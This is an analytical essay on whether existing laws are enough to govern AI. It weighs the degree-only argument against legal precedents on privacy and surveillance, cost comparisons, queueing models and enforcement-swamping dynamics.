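# Speed, Scale and the Argument That Existing Rules Are Enough for AI

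## The argument that existing rules are enough for AI

Since about 2023, legislators in many countries have debated whether artificial intelligence needs its own laws. US states considered around 700 AI bills in 2024 and close to 900 in the first months of 2025, according to FIRE's *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be*, a 2025 commentary from an American free-speech organisation. Opponents of such bills often make the degree-only argument, which holds that existing rules are enough because AI only changes how fast and how often people do things the law has long covered. Companies, scholars and governments all make this argument. Australia's National AI Plan, for instance, relies largely on existing laws.

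The argument that existing rules are enough for AI is hard to judge because "rules" can mean a text or everything that has to happen before the text protects anyone. A statute against fraud can clearly cover chatbots and still protect nobody in a country where nobody investigates fraud.

### The parts of a governance regime

A governance regime is a set of rules together with the people and procedures that detect breaches, judge them, punish them and correct the damage. The rules on fraud, for example, include American common law, which judges build up case by case. Under it, a person who lies about something important to make someone else act must pay for the loss if the victim had good reason to believe the lie. Section 5 of the FTC Act, a federal consumer statute, goes further and forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" even without proof of intent to deceive.

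Suppose an online shop puts a countdown clock on a sale that has no end date, and a customer hurries into buying an overpriced mattress. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) lists fake timers like this among the tricks that fraud and consumer law already prohibit. The rule covers the clock, but somebody has to notice that the clock is fake, perhaps the customer or an investigator at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces Section 5. A court or an agency then has to hear both sides and decide whether the clock would mislead a reasonable buyer. If it would, there has to be a sanction heavy enough and likely enough to deter other shops. The shop also has to take the clock down and refund the customer.

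Regulation has five parts: a rule, detection, judgment, sanction and correction. The rule can be reused without extra work, but the other four take staff time in every case. Even if the wording of fraud law stays the same, an office with the staff to investigate 200 complaints a year will investigate 200 whether it receives 300 or 300,000.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the degree-only argument has four premises:

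1. AI performs acts that people already performed.
2. The rules define those acts by their content or their harm, so speed and number do not matter.
3. The institutions that apply the rules can cope with the new rate.
4. Where they cannot, ordinary adaptation will repair them in time.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what a rule's text covers and whether an AI system's output falls under it. A lawyer can check them at a desk. Premises 3 and 4 are about institutions, and checking them requires knowing about staff, budgets, backlogs and how fast damage spreads. If premises 1 and 2 are true, the law applies to AI. For the law to be enough, premise 3 must be true as well, and wherever it is false the argument depends on premise 4, especially its last two words.

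Premise 2 depends on technology-neutral rules. A technology-neutral rule defines an act by its content or harm and leaves out the tool. Dickinson's example is robbery by sword or by 3D-printed gun, where the wrong lies in the victim's fear and lost property. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, gives a closer one: an employer who turns an applicant away because of race does the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a bad algorithm. For contrast, many American states once made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. That rule names a machine and a speed, and it has aged accordingly. (Some perfectly good rules are about speed or number, of course. A highway speed limit is about nothing else. Premise 2 is a claim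 about the rules people usually have in mind for AI, such as those on fraud, defamation and discrimination.)

Neutral wording may not be enough to keep a legal system working well as technology changes. The legal scholar Bennett Moses concluded in 2007 that neutral drafting may treat existing technologies properly but is ineffective once technology changes. Bennett Moses argued that the aim should be a legal system that continues to treat different technologies fairly, which requires institutions as well as drafting. Dickinson gives the example of the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to write in neutral terms. Home video recorders and digital streaming later led to disputes that members of Congress had not foreseen.

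### General rules and the conditions beneath them

The degree-only argument is older than current AI. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a Chicago conference on the law of the internet that treating it as a separate subject was a mistake. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook 1996), his lecture, takes its title from a boast by a former dean, Gerhard Casper, that the University of Chicago taught no course on the law of the horse. Many cases involve people buying horses, racing them or being kicked by them. A student who read every case about kicks would still understand little of the law of injuries, because its principles only become clear across many kinds of accident. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to develop a sound general law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

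He argued partly from modesty, saying that what he knew about computer networks would be out of date in five years, if not five months. Courts had not yet worked out when a researcher may photocopy a journal article, and lawmakers who had failed to fit the law to the photocopier had little chance with a technology that changed faster.

One passage of the lecture contains almost the entire degree-only argument. The internet makes copying cheaper, so more people may be tempted to break copyright law. Easterbrook thought this might justify more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." He therefore treated the rate of offending as a matter of staffing, which is premise 3 with a larger enforcement budget. Hiring more prosecutors is a sensible response if offences double, but the lecture does not address whether it would work if they increased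 a thousandfold.

Easterbrook also considered something like premise 4. He expected computers to make bargaining cheap, as they had copying, because each file could carry its own terms of use and programs could negotiate and pay automatically. Although he advised doing "by and large, nothing", he also called for a fair amount of institution-building, including new property rights in internet domain names.

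Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was then Easterbrook's colleague, had been in the audience. In his reply, *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) observes that law is only one of four things that constrain behaviour, along with social norms, prices and what he calls architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. Legal rules depend on the other three without mentioning them. His main example is the ban on selling pornography to children. In a shop the ban works because a child cannot easily pass for an adult. Online, the ban still covers the same act and the harm is the same, but the ban stops working because a child's request to a website looks like any other.

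Privacy is a second example. If a guard in a shop wrote down every item a customer looked at, the customer would notice and could go elsewhere. An online shop can keep the same notes without the customer noticing, so the customer never gets the chance to object.

This is a problem for the degree-only argument because it shows that premises 1 and 2 can both be true of a rule that no longer serves its purpose. Lessig was interested in conditions about what people can see. The same logic applies to rules that rest on a human-pace assumption, an unstated condition that acts come slowly enough, or few enough at a time, for people to handle them. Legislators had no reason to write down, for example, that one person can tell only a limited number of lies in a day.

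Lessig did not think every such failure called for a new prohibition. A government could change the legal rule or get the software changed, for example by encouraging browsers that signal that the user is a minor. He wrote that governments had always been able to hide policy in the design of things and that the internet only multiplied the opportunities, but he thought that increase alone raised a constitutional question. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has since made a similar point about AI, that enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. Easterbrook may well have been right about what law schools should teach, but Lessig's point about hidden conditions holds either way.

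### Common law, panic and capture

The fullest recent defence of existing rules is Dickinson's article, whose final version appeared in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* in January 2026. Its slogan is "Fraud is still fraud." Dickinson accepts that new technology often requires some legal innovation, but argues that this usually means working out where the technology fits into existing law, and that judges do this better than legislatures.

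The legal part of the argument is strong. ChatGPT falsely told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, shows that defamation law has never required a human author. A court asks whether the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. A Georgia court once considered a case in which a telephone company had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". A chatbot's maker could be liable because the design was defective, or because the maker learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

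Harder cases exist, and Dickinson does not hide them. A self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there, and no one can trace the error to a particular decision by a programmer. Ordinary fault-finding falters here. Dickinson offers a menu:

- leave the loss to private insurance
- hold the maker liable without proof of fault
- presume carelessness from the accident and let the maker rebut the presumption
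- adopt a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for everyone, human or machine, who does the same task

Dickinson does not choose among them, and for premises 1 and 2 there is no need to. Courts have options, most of them old.

Each of these disputes reaches a court separately, through a claimant who knows about the injury, as Hood did. A person whom a chatbot defames once, in a stranger's private conversation, may never find out, and the definition of defamation doesn't solve that problem. Dickinson's discussion of online sales has the same gap. He grants that online fraud has "proliferated" but concludes that new lawmaking would be a mistake because consumer law is well placed to deal with it. This moves from what the law covers (premise 2) to what it achieves, without showing that the institutions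 can keep up (premise 3).

The article's historical section borrows the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, a burst of public fear that the press inflates and that ends in demands for control. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot contagion". In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers censored themselves for decades. Elevators also frightened people. Judges handled accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, while legislatures passed fussy statutes about who could operate the machines. This record is a good reason to discount alarm, but it is less useful for telling which alarms were false, and one of Dickinson's own examples points the other way.

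The example is the printing press. The English Crown already punished seditious writing savagely, and the rule covered printed pamphlets as well as handwritten ones. But printers worked so fast and produced so much that by the time officials had identified a pamphlet and caught its printer, many copies were in circulation. So the Crown kept its punishments and also required printers to have a licence and books to be approved before publication. Dickinson rightly describes this as an overreaction. It is also a clear failure of premise 3, because the rule stayed the same but the officials who applied it could not keep up with the volume and speed of printing. The example reflects badly on premise 4 too, since the regime did adapt, but its adaptation did more harm than the pamphlets.

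That outcome fits Dickinson's deeper worry about the people who would write new rules. One concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators. Dickinson follows the economist George Stigler in explaining that this happens because a firm stands to gain or lose a lot from a rule, while each member of the public stands to gain or lose very little. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy act. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure, lobbyists helped soften it, and large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones. Dickinson also cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed for a good rule is scattered among millions of people, and the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the process that makes rules for it.

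These objections to new AI statutes are serious, but at most they show that new rules would probably be worse than the old ones. Someone could accept them all and still think the old rules are failing. The objections also apply to much of the consumer law that Dickinson's article recommends, because the FTC enforces it and firms can lobby the FTC too.

FIRE and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, reach similar conclusions with shorter arguments. FIRE, which is concerned with speech, offers the purest form of premise 1. It regards AI as a tool for conveying ideas that "departs in neither essence or purpose" from the typewriter, and it fears that vague duties to prevent discrimination will push developers to make their systems too cautious. Unlike AI, a typewriter needs a typist for every page, but that difference matters to premise 3 rather than premise 1. FIRE would accept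 narrow fixes, and it approves of a Utah statute under which a defendant cannot escape liability by blaming the AI system.

In its commentary on AI and generally applicable law, Cato asks lawmakers to target the bad actor or the harm. Its best example is that judges have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations that an AI system had invented, and needed no new rule to do so. Cato concedes that some old rules may fit AI badly, but it mostly expects them to be too strict, and suggests trial periods in which regulators suspend them. Lyons comes closest to granting the critics' point, writing that if AI reveals that the law protects people poorly, the fault lies with the law and AI "is only the messenger". Lyons may be right about blame, but that doesn't help the people whom the law fails to protect.

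### Whether the law applies and whether it is enough

On April 25, 2023, the US Justice Department, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued a joint statement on enforcing the law against discrimination and bias in automated systems. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, the FTC covers consumer protection, the Bureau covers lending, the Justice Department covers civil rights in housing and elsewhere, and the Commission covers hiring. Rohit Chopra, who then led the Bureau, summarized the agencies' shared position in a line that Cato quotes with approval: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

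The agencies could cite examples of existing rules being applied to AI. In 2022 the Bureau warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from explaining why they had refused someone credit. The same year, existing rules led to a correction at Meta. The Justice Department sued the company, accusing it of letting advertisers aim housing ads by protected characteristics such as race, and under the settlement Meta had to build a new system for delivering the ads.

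Hardly anyone in the debate denies that existing law applies to AI; AI Now and Cato both accept that it does. One successful prosecution can prove that a law applies, but showing that it is sufficient would require data on what share of breaches is detected, how long decisions take, and how much damage happens in the meantime. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, leave open whether generative AI, which produces text and images, requires new laws. They argue that enforcing even the existing ones will take new tools. Regulators learned to audit programs that did one job, such as scoring loan applicants, by comparing the scores with known outcomes. A general chatbot has no single job and often no known right answer, so the same audit has no fixed task or outcome to measure.

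Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* provides the best numerical support for the view that existing rules are enough. In it, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez reports a review of fifty "regulatory gaps" that scholars had attributed to AI in the United States. In 42 percent, the difficulty was uncertainty about how to classify the technology. In 26 percent a rule reached too far or not far enough, in 20 percent AI had made or would make a rule irrelevant or unenforceable, and only 12 percent were novel. Gutierrez concluded that few gaps, if any, called for an overhaul of government. The finding deserves some weight because many advocates of new law stress novelty. But the review counts gaps and does not measure their size. Three of the four categories also concern the fit between a rule and a technology. A problem of pace would show up in unenforceable rules, which the review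 groups with irrelevant ones.

### Which cases test which premise

Premises 1 and 2 are widely accepted, so the useful evidence comes from activities where machines have already sped up a familiar act or increased its volume.

High-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second, tests premise 3 at the correction stage, because a falling market may do its damage before anyone can step in. Spam tests it at the detection and sanction stages, because sending another message costs almost nothing compared with catching another sender. Manual review of cases by courts, agencies and other bodies tests it at the judgment stage.

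Automated propaganda also raises doubts about premise 2. Officials and voters often treat the number of messages as a sign of how many people hold a view, so in that setting the number is part of what the act means. AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, raise doubts about premise 1, because applying the law usually involves identifying a person who performed the act and can answer for it. They also raise doubts about premise 3 wherever a rule relies on someone promptly reporting that something has gone wrong.

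Premise 4 applies in any of these cases where premise 3 fails. The test is how long the repair took and how much harm people suffered while they waited.

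## When a difference of degree counts as a difference in kind

In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, a talk published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier argues that changes in degree can become changes in kind. This contradicts premise 2 of the degree-only argument, which holds that speed and number make no difference to a rule. Schneier expects AI to change society mostly by doing things that people already do competently, and he groups the changes under speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Computers trade shares faster than people can, and he calls high-speed trading "fundamentally different" from ordinary trading. Automated social media accounts can number in the millions, automated enforcement can make some laws impossible to evade, and Go programs use more sophisticated strategies than people do.

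Schneier does not say how fast trading has to be before it becomes fundamentally different, or in what way it differs. His examples also mix new behavior, such as a Go program finding a new strategy, with more of the same behavior, such as a million fake accounts each doing what one already does. This vagueness makes the claim hard to test, because any large increase could be called a change in kind after the fact.

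He is more precise about lawsuits. Suing is expensive, so filing a suit shows the other side that the plaintiff is serious. If AI made suing free, filing would no longer show this, and the courts would receive far more suits than they could hear. Both changes would result from the lower price, even though lawsuits themselves would be the same.

### A test for a qualitative break

The lawsuit example suggests where to look for the change in kind, which is in the institution that handles the acts. A qualitative break is a change in a governance regime, and it has happened when three conditions hold together:

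1. The rule still covers the act.
2. The regime no longer secures the rule's purpose.
3. No affordable increase in the same staff and procedures would restore it.

The office that can investigate 200 fraud complaints a year might have ten investigators who handle 20 cases each. If it must investigate two out of three complaints to keep shops honest, ten investigators are just enough for 300 complaints a year. The office would need 15 investigators for 450 complaints and 10,000 for 300,000. In general, it needs *sN/k* investigators, where *N* is the number of complaints, *s* is the share it must investigate to deter fraud, and *k* is the number of cases one investigator can handle. A break occurs when the office needs more investigators than the public will pay for.

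Besides money, human reaction time is a limit. If the damage takes a second and a person needs a minute to react, no number of extra people will prevent it.

"Affordable" is the vague term in the test. A rich country could hire 10,000 fraud investigators if it cared about nothing else. Using the word honestly means setting a spending limit before looking at the result. That limit could be the most that voters would plausibly spend to get the old protection back.

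The phrase "the same staff and procedures" also matters. If the office acquires software that lets its original ten investigators handle 300,000 complaints a year, a new procedure has repaired the broken regime. So a break does not by itself show that a new prohibition is needed. Easterbrook could agree that the regime had broken and still want the substance of the law left alone.

Several other problems look much the same to a person waiting for a refund. The office with 450 complaints is under strain, and more money used in the same way would fix that. A gap in the rules is a failure of coverage. If the fraud statute applied only to statements by "a salesman" and the shop used a chatbot, even 10,000 investigators would have nothing to charge the shop with. The pacing problem is slow rule-making, which happens in the legislature rather than the fraud office. It may do no harm if the old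 rule still works while a bill sits in committee, and a regime can break even when no new law is needed.

A new kind of act is easier to confuse with a break, because people call both qualitative changes. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of blog posts, argues that machine-learning systems have changed qualitatively as they have grown and will do so again. That claim is about what the systems can do, and it counts against premise 1. A break requires no new ability, since a program that could only repeat one crude lie would cause a break if it repeated the lie often enough.

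Philosophers argued over a similar question when computers were new. James Moor wrote in 1985 that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things for which nobody has worked out a policy. Deborah Johnson thought the moral problems were new species of familiar ones, so that copying software raises old questions about property. Walter Maner went further, arguing that some moral problems would not exist without computers. Herman Tavani replied in 2002 that the case for uniqueness has a weak step, because a technology can have unique features without causing unique moral problems. The test of a break does not depend on which of them was right. Even if a million fake countdown clocks are only a new species of a familiar moral problem, as Johnson's view implies, the fraud office would still be unable to deal with them.

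### Four cases in which quantity mattered

American judges have had to decide whether a difference in amount can change a legal question. The best examples concern privacy, where the law had long relied on the difficulty of gathering information about people.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether journalists could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain any rap sheet, or criminal-history summary, that the FBI held on a man named Charles Medico. The journalists argued that the events on a rap sheet had already been public, so his privacy interest in the summary approached zero. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. Anyone could in principle have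 done that search, but hardly anyone would, and the government called the resulting protection "practical obscurity".

In this case, quantity alone made almost all the difference, since each item could be public while the collection was private. But the Court was only interpreting a privacy exemption in one statute, and it noted that the constitutional question was separate.

The constitutional question arose in cases about tracking cars. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Knotts* that following a car on public roads with a radio beeper was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had used a GPS device to track a car for 28 days. The appeals court, quoted in Welty's *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*,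 had reasoned that no single journey shows the difference between "a day in the life and a way of life".

All nine justices found that the police had searched Jones. The majority opinion rested on the police physically attaching the device to the car, but five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought the long monitoring was itself an intrusion. Justice Samuel Alito explained why in a passage that *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) reproduces. He stated the human-pace assumption more openly than most judges have, writing that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

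In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply to phone data an older rule that lets police search whatever an arrested person is carrying. The opinion describes phones as different from other objects in a pocket "in both a quantitative and a qualitative sense". A phone can hold millions of pages of text, thousands of pictures or hundreds of videos, according to the official summary on FindLaw. The government saw little difference between searching that and searching a pocket. According to SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice John Roberts replied that one might as well equate a ride on horseback with a flight to the moon, since both get a person from one point to another. His comparison is about degree, but the opinion cites both kinds of difference, so it is unclear how far the amount of data alone would have justified the decision.

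In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan recounts the earlier case of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over a week of records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The records located the suspect, Timothy Carpenter, about 101 times a day. Older decisions had held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of what people reveal to a business, such as the numbers they dial or the cheques they deposit. In *Carpenter*, the Court declined to extend those decisions because a week of someone's movements revealed incomparably more than that kind of information.

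Phone companies keep records on everyone, so the police in *Carpenter* could choose a suspect and then reconstruct his past movements. No number of officers could have done that by following him once he became a suspect, so the difference was not only one of degree. *Jones* is therefore better evidence against premise 2, because a big enough team could have done everything the GPS device did.

The old rule covered the tracking in *Jones*, because a car on a public road was open to view whether police followed it for one day or 28. Five justices nevertheless thought the rule no longer protected what the amendment was meant to protect. Hiring more officers could not have fixed this, because the expense of police labour had limited such surveillance and more officers would have weakened that safeguard. So premise 2 is false as a general claim.

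It may still be true of the rules people usually have in mind for AI. These cases concern limits on government and interests that were once protected because infringing them took a lot of work. Under fraud law, the millionth lie is the same offence as the first. Defenders of existing rules can also point out that judges decided all these cases by interpreting old texts, much as Dickinson would expect.

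### The price of following someone

Alito gave no figures for how much cheaper tracking had become, but Bankston and Soltani calculated them. They put the cost of an FBI agent at roughly $50 an hour, based on about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and 2,600 hours of work. They added fuel and service fees but left out the price of equipment, which police can spread over many cases. The phone company charges they used date from 2009.

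| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10.00 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

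Over four weeks, the five cars cost $184,800, about 770 times as much as the GPS device at $240. The beeper saved much less because two agents still had to sit in a car and follow the signal, while the GPS device needs nobody on duty.

Bankston and Soltani turn this into a rule of thumb: a technique that cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They built on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that physical difficulty gives people "structural" rights, which new technology can remove without a change in the law. Surden acknowledged a debt to Lessig, and the idea is close to Lessig's concept of architecture, with cost added.

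The tenfold rule fits the decided cases, since it covers GPS tracking but not beepers. Bankston and Soltani admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also has odd consequences. A GPS device costs the same $240 for any period up to a month, so on their figures it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, and shorter tracking would escape the rule. And if courts compare each technique only with the previous one, as Bankston and Soltani do with GPS and beepers, two successive fivefold cuts in cost would make tracking 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

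A fall in price is only a warning sign that existing rules may no longer be enough. Sending letters, for example, could become ten times cheaper without defeating the purpose of any law. To tell whether a rule has stopped serving its purpose, we have to ask what the old price protected and whether anything else protects it now.

### Drawing a line on a continuum

The ancient heap paradox is an objection to any claim that a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no amount of sand is a heap. By the same reasoning, if a fraud office can cope with 200 complaints, it can cope with 201, and so on up to 300,000.

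The conclusion is absurd, so the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, although philosophers still disagree about where. For legal purposes, it is enough that a blurred boundary can have clear cases on either side. Alito took this view in *Jones*, writing that the line "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark" and declining to say when. The test of a break is a little less vague than the word "heap", because it compares two quantities that someone can estimate, the staff an office needs and the staff it could get. People will still disagree about cases near the boundary.

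Welty reports a sharper, legal version of the objection. Critics of the appeals court's reasoning, which some commentators called the mosaic theory, wondered how a series of acts that are not searches could add up to a search. A collection can reveal things that none of its parts reveals, which is a good answer to the logical part of the objection. For example, one visit to a medical building reveals little, but weekly visits for a year reveal a good deal, and so does the week in which they stop.

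Applying the mosaic theory is harder. The law professor Orin Kerr published a long critique of it in 2012. Bankston and Soltani report his complaint that nobody had coherently explained how to apply the concurring justices' logic to other kinds of surveillance. He also objected to basing the law on how much surveillance people expect, because hardly anyone knows how common it is. Kerr wanted courts to keep judging each step of an investigation separately.

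Yet Kerr had given one of the best accounts of why courts respond to changes of degree. Under his 2011 theory of "equilibrium-adjustment", judges try to restore the balance of power between police and suspects that existed just before a new tool arrived, which need not be the balance of 1791. They tighten the rules when the tool strengthens the police and loosen them when it helps criminals. Kerr counted all three opinions in *Jones* as examples. He therefore accepts that a change of degree can justify a change in the law, and his objection to the mosaic theory is about method.

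In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the line between short and long periods of location tracking. Police investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a place at a given time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, whom the police narrowed down to three, including Okello Chatrie. The data covered two hours, compared with seven days in *Carpenter*, and the government argued that so short a period did not count as a search.

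The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining the data is a search however little the police take, and left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was good enough. Writing for the majority, Kagan asked when it would otherwise start to count as a search: "In two hours, or six hours, or one day, or six days?" If the limit were six hours, could an officer who had used them up by noon start again at 12:30? Alito, in dissent, defended *Carpenter*'s seven-day line. He conceded that the boundary might be hard to place precisely but thought two hours was surely too short.

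So quantity had prompted the new rule, but by 2026 the rule had no quantity threshold. The majority was concerned that the police could reach a store of everyone's past movements, whether they took two hours of it or two years. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* considers this a modest extension of *Carpenter*. Kerr, who had filed a brief supporting the government, found it surprising. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he remarks that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on a phone than in what they do at home. A rule without a threshold is easy to apply, but it can also cover cases beyond the problem that prompted it.

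The decision also came late. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, eleven months before the decision, it moved the location data onto users' devices and, by its own account, could no longer answer such requests.

### A camera on every road

Speed and number can matter even when nobody does anything new and no court reinterprets a law. A country could keep its speed limits, fines and cars as they are but install cameras that identify every driver who exceeds the limit. The rule and the act would stay the same, and only the scale of enforcement would change.

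Suppose a typical driver speeds 200 times a year, officers catch one instance in a thousand, and the fine is $200. The driver pays $40 a year on average. If cameras catch every instance, the same driving costs $40,000 a year, and legislators would have to cut the fine to 20 cents to keep the average at $40. They chose $200 as a penalty that drivers would rarely face. The statute doesn't mention the chance of being caught, but the amount makes little sense unless that chance is low.

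Most people would slow down long before they owed $40,000. Schneier on Security points out that everyone commits driving violations all the time and that automatic enforcement would change how people drive. If the purpose of the speed limit is safer roads, the cameras serve it better than the officers did, so the limit has not broken under condition 2. Some people would say the law was finally working as written.

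The cameras may still overload the courts that hear disputed tickets. Suppose the country has ten million drivers, who now each speed only twice a year. The cameras issue 20 million tickets, where officers used to issue two million. If drivers contest one ticket in fifty, the courts go from 40,000 hearings a year to 400,000. Whether this strains the courts or breaks them may depend on whether the country is willing to pay for ten times as many hearings.

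Officers had also been making decisions that the statute didn't cover. They could let off a driver who was rushing someone to hospital, or a friend. The cameras would end both practices, and a legislature that wanted to keep excusing emergencies would have to add that exception to the statute.

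## How steady growth produces sudden failure

Speed cameras could multiply a court's hearings by ten in a single year. Growth is usually slower, but an office can work almost normally through years of it and then fail within weeks. Premise 4 of the degree-only argument, that ordinary adaptation will repair overloaded institutions in time, owes much of its appeal to the expectation that an office that gets slightly busier every year will notice and hire people soon enough. Simple models show four ways slow growth can lead to sudden failure: backlogs, enforcement swamping, late correction and falling costs.

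### A queue close to its limit

Suppose a court registry can clear 100 cases a day, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of days from a case's arrival to its completion is 1 divided by the difference between daily capacity and daily arrivals.

| Arrivals per day | Average days to clear a case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
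| 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Above 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In an eight-hour working day, 0.02 days is about ten minutes. Going from 50 arrivals to 90 adds only 38 minutes to the average, but going from 90 to 99 adds more than seven hours.

Cases have to wait even when the registry is below capacity, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A clerk with nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save those hours for a busy afternoon. The less spare time the registry has, the longer it takes to recover from each rush, and the more likely another rush is to begin before it has recovered.

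The formula follows from two observations. First, by Little's law, the average number of open cases equals the arrivals per day times the average time each case stays open. With 99 arrivals a day and an average of *W* days, there are 99*W* open cases. Second, a new case stays open until all of those and then the case itself have been handled, and each takes a hundredth of a day on average. So *W* = (99*W* + 1)/100, which gives *W* = 1. Agner Krarup Erlang founded this branch of mathematics, queueing theory, when he modelled calls arriving at the Copenhagen telephone exchange.

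Above 100 arrivals a day, the average wait keeps growing. At 110 a day, the backlog grows by ten cases a day, so after a year 3,650 cases are open and a new one waits more than five weeks. If arrivals then drop to 90 a day, the registry needs another year to clear the backlog.

This sudden failure is usually only strain. If the registry facing 110 arrivals raises its capacity to 120, the average time falls to 0.1 days once the registry has cleared its backlog. The failure becomes a qualitative break only if arrivals grow beyond what any affordable staff could handle.

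The formula describes a single clerk who takes cases in order and never speeds up, serving people who never give up waiting. Real registries sort cases by importance. If 20 of the 110 daily cases are urgent and the clerk interrupts other work to handle them, they take 0.0125 days each, the same as if there were no other cases. The clerk then clears only 80 of the other 90 each day, so the whole shortage falls on the less urgent cases. That may be a good outcome if the sorting is accurate.

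Some people also give up waiting. If enough do, the backlog stops growing and the waiting time levels off, but in the long run ten people a day get no decision. The registry's waiting-time figures would then make its service look better than it is. Overloaded reviewers may also read each case less carefully and make more mistakes.

### Safety in numbers

The number of arrivals in the queue doesn't depend on how well the registry is coping, but the number of offences does depend on enforcement, because people are more likely to break a rule when they think they will get away with it. When offences multiply and enforcement capacity does not, each offender's chance of punishment falls, and the lower risk attracts more offenders. Kleiman (2005) describes this as enforcement swamping in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Justice Department.

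For someone who cares only about money, an offence pays when the gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of punishment. Suppose an office can investigate 100 offences a month, always proves its case, and imposes a penalty of $50 for an offence that gains the offender $1. With 1,000 offences a month, the chance of punishment is one in ten and the expected penalty is $5. With 5,000, the expected penalty falls to $1, which equals the gain, and above that number offending pays.

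Suppose 20,000 people could each commit the offence once a month. If nobody else does, an offender gains $1 and is certain to be fined $50. If everybody does, the expected penalty is 25 cents, so anyone who stops gives up $1 to save 25 cents. Both states are stable because nobody gains by changing course alone. The tipping point is 5,000 offenders, where the expected penalty equals the $1 gain. With fewer offenders, the penalty exceeds the gain, so people drop out and the risk rises for those who remain. With more, offending is profitable, so others join and the risk falls for everyone.

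As long as fewer than 5,000 people are able to commit the offence, the bad state cannot last, because the expected penalty would exceed $1 even if all of them offended. Once slow growth takes their number past 5,000, the bad state becomes possible, although everyone may still be obeying the rule and the office may have almost nothing to do.

Then a shock occurs, perhaps a false rumour that the office has closed, and 6,000 people offend in one month. The expected penalty falls to 83 cents, so others join in, and eventually all 20,000 are offending. Even if everyone has learned by then that the rumour was false, they keep offending, because the number of offences alone keeps the risk low. An office that treats all offenders alike would now need more than 400 investigations a month to make offending unprofitable, compared with the 100 that used to keep order. It could return to 100 once most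 people had stopped.

Kleiman gives the example of a car park meant for shoppers. Each day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally elsewhere and risking a $30 ticket, and one officer can write 100 tickets. If all of them park illegally, each expects to lose $3, which is less than legal parking costs, so none has a reason to stop. Kleiman calls this the Boston equilibrium, and the one where drivers obey the rules the Minneapolis equilibrium. Four officers would raise the expected loss to $12, but drivers might take weeks or months to notice. Ten officers could ticket every car and might end the illegal parking in a week, because few drivers would blame bad luck for two or three tickets in a row.

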